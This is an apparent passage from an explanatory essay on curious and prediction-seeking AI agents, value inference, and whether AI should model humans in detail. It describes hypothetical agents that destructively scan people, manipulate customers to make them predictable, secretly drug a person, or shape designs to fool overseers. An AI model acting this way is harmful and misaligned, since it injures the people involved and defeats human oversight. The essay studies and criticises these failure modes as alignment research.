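According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution was to reward learning progress. An agent can't get better at predicting random pictures, so it gets no reward for watching them. Researchers still build on the idea. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), for instance, rewards improvement in the agent's model. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested two of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards in a grid of 900 cells, where half the cells were predictable and half showed 200 random binary digits at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent's average error on the predictable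 half was 7.11 with one reward and 2.94 with the other. The best possible error on the random half was about 7.07, so with the first reward, the agent predicted the predictable cells about as poorly as an ideal agent would predict the random ones.

Rewarding learning progress doesn't make an agent settle for predicting behaviour, however. The agent loses interest in a person once its instruments can't improve its forecasts, but a better instrument would let it make progress again. Csaky expects such agents to spend resources on better senses when they can, and says their underlying objective is to predict the hidden state of the environment "in its totality". Applied to a person, that objective would make mechanistic completeness, or something close to it, an intended goal. Csaky's formula does subtract penalties from the reward for observing, acting, computing and remembering, but these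 account only for burdens on the agent, not on whatever it observes.

### Agents that want only knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world entirely, and which needs no teacher to provide rewards. Most other curious agents explore in order to achieve something else, such as finding the exit from a maze.

A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how its environment works, and gives each a probability. Its own forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. The information it expects from an observation is then

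information = entropy of the averaged forecast − average entropy of the separate forecasts

Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Its averaged forecast is 75% heads, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The toss has an entropy of 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it is two-headed, for an average of 0.5 bits. The agent's expected reward for watching one toss is the difference, 0.31 bits. If every hypothesis gives the same probabilities for a television's random pictures, the two entropies are equal and the expected reward for watching is zero.

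An entropy-seeking agent's reward is the first term without the second subtracted. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the two goals coincide when every environment the agent considers is deterministic, because each hypothesis then makes a definite forecast and the second term is zero. In a stochastic environment, the entropy-seeking agent gets distracted by noise.

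*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines the agent that subtracts the second term and proves that it doesn't count noise as information. The agent also avoids inescapable traps and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. If its possible actions included altering a person's synapses, learning their consequences would bring it close to mechanistic completeness, for the same reason as with Richens and Everitt's agents.

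How much detail the agent looks for in the brain depends on its hypotheses. London and colleagues concluded that the precise timing of most spikes in the cortex is noise. If the timing is random under all the agent's hypotheses, recording it teaches the agent no more than watching the television does. If the timing follows from the exact starting state of the brain under some of them, each spike is evidence about that state and may be worth recording.

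This goal is coherent, and an agent can complete it, because the total information it can expect to gain is no more than its initial uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. For the toy person that is ten bits, and this agent, like the one rewarded for each bit, would get them all from a single scan, even if the scan killed her. The trap theorem doesn't rule out harm to her, because it concerns traps for the agent.

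As theory, this agent does what its inventors intended, but it would be a misspecified design for a machine that has to operate among people, because nothing in the formula depends on what happens to them.

### Learning only what a forecast needs

Machine-learning researchers face a practical version of this choice when labelled data are expensive. In *active learning*, a program chooses which examples a person should label for it. A common method, called BALD, picks the example x whose label y should give the most information about the model's parameters θ:

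BALD(x) = expected value of { H[θ] − H[θ | x, y] }

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that this often rewards the wrong information. Their alternative is the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG. It draws a random case x* from those the program will have to predict, and measures how much the new label would reduce uncertainty about the label y* of that case:

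EPIG(x) = expected value of { H[y* | x*] − H[y* | x*, x, y] }

They show how large the difference can be with a program that learns an unknown smooth curve from noisy measurements. The program only needs to know the curve between 0 and 1, but it takes M measurements, at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². The curve's values at points more than a few units apart are almost unrelated, so each measurement adds about half a bit of information about the curve as a whole. With M = 100, the program gains about 50 bits, and practically none of them concern the part between 0 and 1. As M grows, the information about the whole curve goes to infinity, while the information about the part between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

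Bickford Smith and colleagues then compared the two methods by running each 100 times on an artificial problem with 100,000 unlabelled points and a limit of 50 labels. BALD did worse than picking points at random because it kept selecting points at the extreme edges. It also got worse as the pool grew, since a bigger pool contains more such points, but EPIG avoided this problem.

With real data, the researchers allowed 300 labels and repeated each experiment 20 times. On telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG matched or beat BALD. They also used images of handwritten digits. In one version, the program only had to tell 1s from 7s, but all ten digits were equally common in the pool, so four-fifths of the images were irrelevant. EPIG's advantage over BALD was greatest in this version. EPIG still did well when the researchers didn't tell the program which digits mattered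 and the program drew its target cases from the pool.

For a café's purposes, a customer's brain is much like that pool of digits, and an agent rewarded by EPIG would ignore most of the brain.

The idea goes back to David MacKay in 1992. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) introduced the name EPIG for it and also tested a version that starts from BALD and discounts information that wouldn't help with a given set of test cases. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses EPIG with a type of model that makes it simpler to calculate, because the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the result of the new measurement.

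EPIG requires someone to specify what the program should predict, and the wider the range of circumstances those predictions must cover, the more the agent has to learn about the customer's brain. The original experiments also treated every label as equally burdensome to obtain. EPIG measures only what the agent would learn, so an agent that can choose between asking a customer a question and cutting up her brain needs a reward that also accounts for the difference between those actions.

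### Trying everything

Exploration can also be dangerous for the explorer. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that explore in order to find rewards. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually acts as well as possible from whatever position it has reached:

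V* − V^π → 0 with probability 1

Here V^π is the future reward the agent can expect from its own policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V* is what it could expect from the best policy, starting from the same position.

Their theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven: no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, any event is certain either to happen or to become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

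To see why, suppose the agent has tried something 50 times and never tries it again, though it keeps getting the chance. There is a computable environment that has been identical to the real one so far, but in which the 51st attempt brings maximal rewards forever. An agent that never makes that attempt would fall short in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying, infinitely often, everything it keeps getting the chance to try, except in a heaven, where it could stop because its rewards would already be near the maximum. If each attempt at something carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

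The theorem covers any event, so it applies to people too. If the agent keeps having opportunities to kill everyone in the café, it will eventually do so. Those opportunities could end, for instance if somebody locked the scanner away. The theorem gives no timescale, and no practical system comes with a guarantee for every computable environment.

The result is consistent with the finding that Orseau and colleagues' agent avoids traps. Their agent values information and would learn nothing more in a trap, so it has a reason to avoid any trap it can foresee. An agent that must end up optimal in every environment, however, eventually has to try actions even when it foresees a trap.

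Without the guarantee, an agent can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an ideal Bayesian agent with two actions. One always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing at first but may start paying 1 at some unknown time. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it assigns only about a 1% chance to that action ever paying. Trying again is then worth at most 0.455, while never trying again is worth 0.5, so the agent sensibly stops trying.

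They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. It is more likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it needs the mentor goes to zero. This makes exploration about as safe as the mentor, so a mentor willing to dissect people would provide no protection.

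### The maximally curious AI

In July 2023 Elon Musk launched the company xAI to build an artificial general intelligence whose overarching purpose would be "just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023). He also presented this as a safety plan, arguing that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

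The company, now called SpaceXAI, says in *Understand the Universe* that its mission is to build AI systems that help humanity understand the universe, and describes its chatbot Grok as designed "to maximize truth and objectivity". Helping humanity understand the universe is a safer goal than simply understanding it, because it requires humans to exist. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026), Musk has also presented training on his employees' work as a way to build human-aligned AI, so he is evidently not relying on curiosity alone.

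Burda and colleagues' experiments offer Musk some support. Their curious agents kept games going because a game in progress was less predictable than a restart. But the researchers suspect that curiosity worked so well because game designers arrange levels to reward exploration. Nobody designed the universe so that satisfying an AI's curiosity would also be good for people. Curious agents also did worse than random ones in some games.

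Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He likes the motive but thinks that a maximally curious AI would be bad for people and that nobody knows how to build one. He points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also lose interest in flourishing once it had learned all about it.

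Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study people. The AI might do better to dissect a few thousand of them, learn the basic principles, and then run many simulations. The simulated people could be as crude as those in the computer game SimCity if that took fewer resources. This AI would want detail from a sample of people and would make do with rough models after that, rather than aim for a mechanistically complete model of every person.

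The toy person helps show which kind of curiosity would lead there. Suppose there are many people like her, and the same bit controls everyone's choices, but the agent doesn't know which of the ten it is. Learning that rule gives the agent log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, however many people there are. If the agent has long records of their choices, scanning ten people is enough to identify the bit, because the chance that any other bit fits all ten equally well is below 1%. An agent curious only about the rule would then stop, but one rewarded for every bit would have a reason to scan everybody, because each further person would give it nine new bits.

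Other objections concern what an AI might learn to want in training. Suppose its trainers reward all behavior that looks curious, such as exploring jungles and sending probes to distant moons. The AI might learn to want to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system so that it could be certain it knew every fact about it. It might also stop people having children, because more people would make the solar system more complicated. Or, if it judged how interesting something was by its complexity, it might replace people with random noise.

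These outcomes depend on different definitions of curiosity. An agent that seeks prediction error or entropy is drawn to random noise, but Orseau and colleagues' agent is not. Emptying the solar system makes sense only if the reward depends on how little remains unknown. An agent rewarded for what it learns from observations gets no reward for destroying things it hasn't observed, and has an incentive to create new things to learn about. So a designer could rule out some of Alexander's examples by choosing a better formula. His main point still holds, because trainers can't yet be sure which definition an AI has learned.

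He adds that the order of decisions matters. If Musk first builds an AI that follows orders, he can then tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. If he builds one that is only curious, he can't reverse that decision.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply to both Musk and Schmidhuber in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. They say Schmidhuber believed that an AI that wanted to make things as simple as possible would love humans, because humans are good at finding simple explanations. They compare this to hoping that an AI that loved symmetry would protect people because their bodies are symmetrical, when a powerful AI could rearrange the same atoms into something far more symmetrical.

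Even if an AI could only use humans, it would have no reason to keep today's people or leave them free. Farmers who wanted eggs bred hens that laid more and kept them in cheap, cramped conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI will keep people alive and well only if it cares about them at least a little.

The argument is convincing for an AI that has only one goal and enough power to rebuild the world around it. It is weaker for an AI with limited power, which might have to study people as they are. It also does not rule out an AI that is curious but, like most human scientists, has other goals that protect people.

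Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a very capable AI would be curious for its own sake. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they argue that calculating the value of information can do everything useful that curiosity does, and that an AI might replace its inborn curiosity with that calculation. They consider this likely but not certain. If they are right, most capable AIs would want brain scans only to serve some other goal, and Musk couldn't count on an AI staying curious.

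### Changing people to make them predictable

An agent rewarded for predicting what people will do, rather than for knowing everything about them, gains nothing from details that don't improve its predictions. This narrower goal doesn't fully protect people, because there are still at least two ways for the agent to gain by harming or manipulating them.

The agent may study some people destructively to predict others. Suppose a café chain's agent could fatally scan one customer, and the chain has a million others who each order once a day. If the scan taught the agent enough about brains in general to get one more order right in every thousand, the agent would gain 1,000 correct drinks a day and lose at most one, the drink it would have served to the dead customer. No experiment described so far suggests that a scan would help nearly this much. But an agent that counts only correct drinks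 would still gain more than it lost if the scan improved just one order in 900,000.

An agent can also change the people it is predicting. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020 for forecasts that affect what they forecast. The error that matters for such a forecast is

performative error = average error on the behaviour that people show when the forecast is in use

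Suppose the café customer orders coffee on 80% of days if nobody interferes. If the café pours a coffee as she walks in, she accepts it 95% of the time, perhaps out of politeness. A café that always forecasts coffee and pours it is then right 95% of the time. Adding a thermometer to the order log only raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, so the café improves its forecasts more by influencing her than by learning about her.

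If the café pours tea instead, she might accept it 60% of the time. Once the café routinely pours tea, tea is the best forecast according to its records. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the behaviour it produces. The coffee and tea forecasts are both stable, though the customer would mostly have ordered coffee if left alone. So a good accuracy score doesn't show that a model has captured what a person would have done without it.

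*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, examines when a learning system will exploit such effects. A program that learns only to get today's forecast right has no incentive to influence tomorrow's customers. But if the café's owners try several programs for months, then keep and copy those with the best records, they will tend to keep programs whose forecasts happened to make customers more predictable, even if nobody intended this and no program planned it. In the paper's simulations, adding an outer layer of learning of this sort could reveal a previously hidden incentive.

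They also tested a remedy in which the learning programs are repeatedly moved between environments, so that a program rarely benefits from changes it has caused. In the café example, each program would serve a different group of customers every day. This reduces the incentive only if the groups are separate. If every program nudges its customers towards coffee, each one gets customers whom the others have already made more predictable.

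## Inferring values and limiting the detail of human models

A café that pours a customer's coffee as she walks in can predict that she will probably drink it without learning whether she wanted it. An AI meant to help her needs to know what she values, which her choices may not reflect, since people often choose things they later regret. Learning people's values is therefore the strongest candidate for a goal that designers would deliberately set but couldn't achieve by predicting choices. Some researchers conclude that AI developers need to know more about the brain. Others would rather keep models of people crude because they worry about what an AI might do with a detailed one.

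### One order, two explanations

Suppose the customer orders coffee at five every afternoon and then sleeps badly. Compared with tea, the taste of coffee is worth 2 to her, and a bad night costs her 3. Tea would be better for her, since 2 − 3 = −1. But if she gives only half weight to anything that happens later, coffee seems better at the moment she orders:

2 − ½ × 3 = 0.5

In that case she is making a mistake. Or she may be weighing everything correctly, and a bad night lowers the coffee's value by only 1.5. Coffee is then worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to her, so she is right to order it. Both explanations predict the same order, but a helpful waiter would suggest tea if she is mistaken and bring the coffee if she isn't.

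Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which is whatever procedure turns those values into behaviour. The resulting behaviour in every situation is her policy π, so

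p(R) = π

An observer cannot infer a person's reward function R from their policy π alone. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π.

The observer in this theorem already knows what the person would do in every situation, so an AI could have perfect predictive sufficiency and still have no idea what that person wants.

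This ignorance can lead to large losses. Suppose serving the drink she values is worth 1, serving the other is worth 0, and the agent serves coffee with probability q. It loses q on average if she values tea and 1 − q if she values coffee, and one of these is always at least ½. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

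Watching the customer in more situations does not by itself reveal her values. If the café asks her in the morning to choose her afternoon drink, both the taste and the bad night are still in the future. She halves both, so coffee is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and she chooses tea. At five she changes her mind and orders coffee. Most people would say that she is mistaken at five, but she might really care less about sleep in the afternoon than in the morning. The order log is consistent with both explanations, so someone has to decide which choice reflects her values.

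### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right values

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. These explanations all fit the customer's orders:

| What she values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Taste and sleep | She halves the weight of anything that happens later |
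| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule for what to order, whatever her values |
| Ordering exactly what she orders | She always picks the action with the highest value |
| Ordering anything else | She always picks the action with the lowest value |
| Bad-tasting drinks and lying awake | She decides as a short-sighted person with the opposite values would |

A program that contains her values and her planner can compute her orders by applying the planner to the values, so no explanation can be much simpler than the shortest program that computes the orders. The three explanations in the middle of the table each consist of that shortest program plus a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The last explanation is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one at the top. An agent that adopted it would predict every order correctly but try to give her whatever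 she most dislikes.

These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though not for a language contrived to make the right answer short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to give the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

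The shortest program for the customer's orders may contain something like wants and beliefs, because separating the two can make behaviour easier to describe. Someone who knows what she wants can predict how she will respond to news about decaffeinated coffee without a new rule. An AI might find these wants and beliefs in the program, but simplicity gives it no reason to treat that part of the program as her values, and no way to choose between those values and their opposites.

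### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which values are likely or what counts as a mistake. The agent can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions.

Existing methods contain such assumptions already. A common one is that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose an option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If the customer orders coffee on 95% of afternoons, this rule puts its value above that of tea by

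ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9

The more regularly she makes the mistake, the more strongly the program concludes that she wants coffee.

Asking people to compare or rate options doesn't avoid the problem. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that learning from human feedback always requires assuming a model of how people form preferences. They tested whether researchers could influence people to express preferences that fit the assumed model better. This may be reasonable for making a questionnaire clearer, but an AI that learned to do it could make its model of people's values look more accurate by changing what those people say.

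Human writing is a more promising source of normative assumptions, since it is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls once worrying that a robot tidying a room would destroy a carefully built house of cards because it lacked the common sense to leave it alone. Google's language model Gemini can now infer that the person probably cares about the house of cards. Dragan still worries that developers don't know how to make this knowledge the goal a system pursues. They could ask the model what people want, but its answers are unreliable. In one of her examples, a model answered "no" to a moral question when asked to explain its answer and "yes" when asked for only one word.

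If Dragan is right, the missing step is to connect an AI's goals to what it already understands about people, and more data about people's brains wouldn't obviously help with that.

### Whether a brain scan would break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of a poker player called Alice to discuss looking inside a person's head. She holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She would make the same decision if she wanted money and judged Bob's hand from the cards, or if she was attracted to Bob, wanted to flatter him by letting him win, and judged his hand from his confidence.

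If Alice were a computer program, her code might settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half. But this works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" really represent those things, and the parts of a brain have no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that internal detail may reveal preferences that behaviour leaves open, provided somebody can first work out what the brain's parts mean.

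Suppose a brain scan of the customer who orders coffee at five finds one signal that tracks the taste of coffee and another that tracks tomorrow's tiredness, and shows that the second is halved before the two are compared. This would be good evidence that she doesn't order by a fixed rule. But the halving might be an error in how she weighs the future, or it might reflect how little she cares about tomorrow. We couldn't tell which from the scan, even if it recorded every synapse involved.

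Evidence about cognitive mechanisms can still help in inferring values once someone has made an assumption about mistakes. If people agree that a choice doesn't reflect someone's values when she has forgotten a relevant fact, then evidence about her memory bears on what she values, and a simple question may be enough to obtain it. Armstrong's later research plan uses a similar level of detail. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, the plan is to collect a person's simple comparisons, such as "A is better than B", together with the mental model she was using when she made them, and then combine them, giving priority to her preferences about her own preferences.

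Learning a person's values is a coherent goal, and one designers intend, as long as it comes with a standard for what counts as a mistake. Without that standard, an agent told to find a person's true values could keep collecting neural detail indefinitely, because no measurement would determine what they are.

### Proposals to use more of the brain

Some researchers nevertheless think that AI safety depends on better neuroscience. According to a commenter's restatement, *Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment* argues that developers need to define concepts such as deception to know whether an AI is deceiving them, and that the best way to test a definition is to check it against what happens in humans.

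The commenter doubts that this is necessary. A language model might give false answers because it believes something else, or because the conversation has led it to play a character who gets things wrong. A definition based on human lying might miss the second case, though both are harmful. Developers could instead define deception by its effects, find what produces them inside the model, and change it. This reply works well for preventing a known kind of bad behaviour, but it helps less with behaviour that nobody has thought to define.

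Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants to use neuroscience to reverse-engineer human social drives so that the builders of a brain-like AI could give it similar ones. He distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn from experience, chiefly the cortex, from older parts such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply innate drives. Hunger is one such drive, and he thinks others underlie compassion and the wish for approval.

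A central difficulty is that genes can't specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent a friend's sadness, yet the drive has to respond to it. This resembles the problem of labelling the parts of Alice's program. A solution might look like a page of pseudocode, supported by measurements of a few circuits. It would describe drives that people share, so it wouldn't require any particular person's microstate. Byrnes's plan also avoids some of the difficulty of inferring values, because the AI would develop its own concern for people from its drives and experience. That concern might not be reliable, since human social drives also produce envy and revenge.

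The most comprehensive set of proposals is a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They start from the observation that humans cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore fairly safely, understand what others mean and can cooperate. They attribute these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and evaluate seven ways of using neuroscience to give AI systems similar abilities. Most of them need much less than the microstate:

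| Proposal | What it takes from the brain |
|---|---|
| Copy the robustness of the senses | The way sensory systems represent what they detect |
| Train AI systems on brain data | Patterns of recorded activity |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | What its learning processes are trying to optimise |
| Build better cognitive architectures | Models of how people reason |
| Borrow neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Only the methods |
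| Simulate a brain and body together | Recorded activity and behaviour |
| Build a biophysically detailed model | Wiring, cell properties and activity |

Only detailed simulation of whole brains comes close to mechanistic completeness. Mineault and colleagues expect it to be many years away and very inefficient. Nobody has yet convincingly emulated even a worm. But they also warn that it is hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety, so a researcher who studies only the brain's goals or algorithms might miss a detail that makes people robust. They therefore recommend working at several levels and copying selected properties.

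Their case against copying a whole brain is partly moral. A faithful copy would reproduce human prejudice and aggression as well as kindness, and even choosing an admirable person to copy would raise hard questions about identity and values. The Transmitter similarly says that researchers "don't have to import brains wholesale". It adds that many of the relevant abilities are poorly understood, including how people simulate each other's minds to cooperate.

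The brain's loss functions can differ from a person's values, although inferring those functions sounds closest to inferring values. For example, the customer's brain might have learning processes that reward sugar, while she wishes she liked sugar less. The roadmap's methods include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour and so needs the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

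### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky has suggested the opposite approach. The article *Behaviorist genie* on Arbital, a website where he explained many of his ideas about AI safety, describes an AI that understands material objects and technology very well but can model minds only through an approved class of coarse models. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out tasks for its users, and "behaviorist" recalls psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

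In the café example, the approved class might include a count of past orders adjusted for the weather, but nothing that represents the customer's reasoning. The restriction is meant to make it harder for the AI to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and to stop it from accidentally creating simulated people. It might also prevent the AI from modelling its own mind well enough to improve itself easily.

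To enforce the restriction, the designers would need a class of models that are both useful and clearly safe, and a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people affect. For example, the price of coffee beans depends on what traders expect, and the length of the café's queue depends on when nearby offices close. In one possible design, human monitors approve each new subject before the AI models it. According to Arbital, this could become demanding if the AI requested a new subject every second, which would mean 86,400 decisions a day.

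Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, replied that he could imagine the idea becoming relevant one day but didn't think it was worth much attention yet. He thought people were unlikely to accept such a large loss of usefulness. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier, since an AI that is safe only while it isn't thinking about people has a serious design flaw that will probably cause trouble in some other way.

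The second objection is a strong argument against relying on the restriction alone, but a weaker one against adding it to other protections, since a flawed system might do less damage if it knew less about its operators.

### When a model might be a person

Yudkowsky's concern about simulated people is based on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called *mindcrime*, moral harm that occurs within an AI's own computations. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains that an AI trying to predict someone accurately might run a model detailed enough to be conscious. If the AI then made the model suffer, or deleted it, it might have harmed a person.

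The model could be a person without being a copy of anyone. It could lack the customer's memories, just as a stranger does. Arbital considers it almost certain that a conscious being doesn't require neural-level detail, and says that a model could be a person even if it treats some parts of the mind abstractly. Mechanistic completeness therefore doesn't reliably separate safe models from unsafe ones. On this view, an AI that sought only predictive sufficiency could still commit mindcrime if the task was hard enough.

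An AI might simulate many possible versions of each person. If it ran 1,000 versions of each of the café chain's million customers, it would create a billion minds, most of them very short-lived. A more efficient AI might avoid this by calculating with probabilities instead of running separate simulations, but Arbital argues that even an efficient model of a range of possible people might contain enough of the right computation to be conscious.

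The argument depends on the claim that some computations can be conscious, which many philosophers dispute. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue would see no harm in any model of this kind, including a complete brain emulation. But nobody knows which properties make something conscious, and Arbital points out that our ignorance doesn't show that any particular model is not a person. Still, hardly anyone would worry that the order log is a person.

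Designers would like a *nonperson predicate*, a test that classifies a program as either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test may answer "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never classify a person as "definitely not a person". A test that always answered "don't know" would meet that condition but be useless, so the test must also clear some programs that model people well enough for the task.

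A test for whether a program is a person can't rely on a list of approved program types, because sufficiently flexible types can contain any computation. Even a simulation of gravity could in principle represent objects arranged as a computer that runs a mind. Searching for the most accurate model that passes the test makes this problem worse, because that model may be a person the test failed to detect. The test must also avoid creating a person while examining a program, so it can't run the program and ask it how it feels.

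Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much understanding an AI would need to avoid mindcrime. Christiano thought even a primitive understanding of people's views would be enough to rule out the worst cases, and that the AI could ask about marginal cases or avoid them. Yudkowsky replied that learning what people mean by "person" accurately enough to apply the term to unfamiliar programs might itself require simulating people.

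Christiano's approach seems sensible when a wide safety margin has few drawbacks. An AI serving a café customer doesn't need to simulate the customer's inner life to choose between coffee and tea, so it can avoid such simulations even without a theory of consciousness. The difficulty remains for tasks where the most accurate forecasts require a detailed model of a mind.

### Working without human models

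Another argument for restraint doesn't depend on consciousness. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, proposed more work on AI systems that don't model humans. They distinguish what people prefer on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as looking at a plan and approving it. A model of people mostly captures the procedures.

They imagine an AI that designs a city's transport system. The city's officials examine the design, and it looks good. Suppose that half of the AI's designs are good, and that officials approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, officials might approve only 20% of its bad designs. An approved design is then good with probability

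0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

If the AI has a model of what officials like, and has used it to polish its designs, they might approve 80% of the bad ones. The probability falls to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

The officials' approval now provides almost no evidence of quality. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject. Avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem completely, because engineers who keep fixing an AI until its designs look good will also tend to select designs that fool them. But this selection is weaker, because it happens only when people examine the results.

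They also worry about ordinary programming errors. If an error reverses the sign of an AI's goal, it is better for the goal to concern abstract puzzles than human preferences. Such an error would have the same effect as adopting the reversed explanation of the café customer's orders. They add that accurate models of humans are close to manipulation "in design space", because a small change may be enough to turn a system that has such a model into one that uses it against people.

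Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult. Even the task of designing a transport system contains information about people, because the system has to suit its passengers. An AI that knew nothing about human wishes might solve well-specified technical problems, but someone would still have to use the solutions to improve the world. They conclude that developers should model humans either very well or not at all.

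Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that modelling people makes manipulation easier, but thinks that avoiding it would sacrifice useful oversight. An AI that designs bridges can learn from whether its bridges stand. If people also judge its reasoning, they can catch bad reasoning before it produces a bad bridge, but their feedback will teach the AI something about them. Shah thinks developers are much less likely to reach safe and powerful AI with hardly any human modelling than with good oversight. He would still prefer AI systems to work on physics and engineering before sales and marketing, because he thinks how much an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task.

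Garrabrant replies that oversight may fail where it matters most. He thinks that with enough research, overseers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but he is much less hopeful that they could tell whether an AI thinking about people is cooperating with them or manipulating them. The disagreement is largely about how good oversight can become, and neither has an experiment that settles it. Even overseeing an AI that reasons only about physics gives it some information about its overseers, so the practical choice is usually how much human modelling to allow.

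### What a cap on detail would have to limit

A cap on the size of a model, or on the level at which it describes people, would be the easiest to define but would do little to prevent manipulation. A model's usefulness for manipulation depends on whether it predicts how people will respond to what an agent can do to them. For example, a café can steer a customer towards coffee or tea by pouring a drink before she orders, and it needs only a record of how often she accepts each one. A complete map of her synapses that nobody could interpret would not give the café this power.

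A cap on the detail of human models that excluded every prediction that could be used to exploit someone would also exclude most of the useful ones. A doctor needs to know how a patient will respond to bad news, and a teacher needs to know which explanation a student will understand. The same knowledge can be used to help or exploit someone, so limiting it restricts both uses.

Knowing someone's values doesn't remove the danger either. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can override a person's behaviour by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Suppose the agent has correctly inferred that the customer's coffee at five is a mistake that lowers her reward by 1 each day. If it pours tea, and she accepts it 60% of the time, her reward rises by an average of 0.6. If it secretly gives her a drug that removes her desire for coffee, her reward rises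 by 1. An agent that only maximises her inferred reward would choose the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination, so the designers would have to add a value for leaving her in charge of her own choices.

The possible harms require different limits. To prevent mindcrime, developers would have to restrict which computations an AI may run, and they have no test for which ones to forbid. To prevent manipulation, they would have to restrict what an AI may do to people and what tasks it works on. A destructive brain scan is the easiest harm to prevent, because it requires physical access to a person and a scanner, which others can control without inspecting the AI's model.
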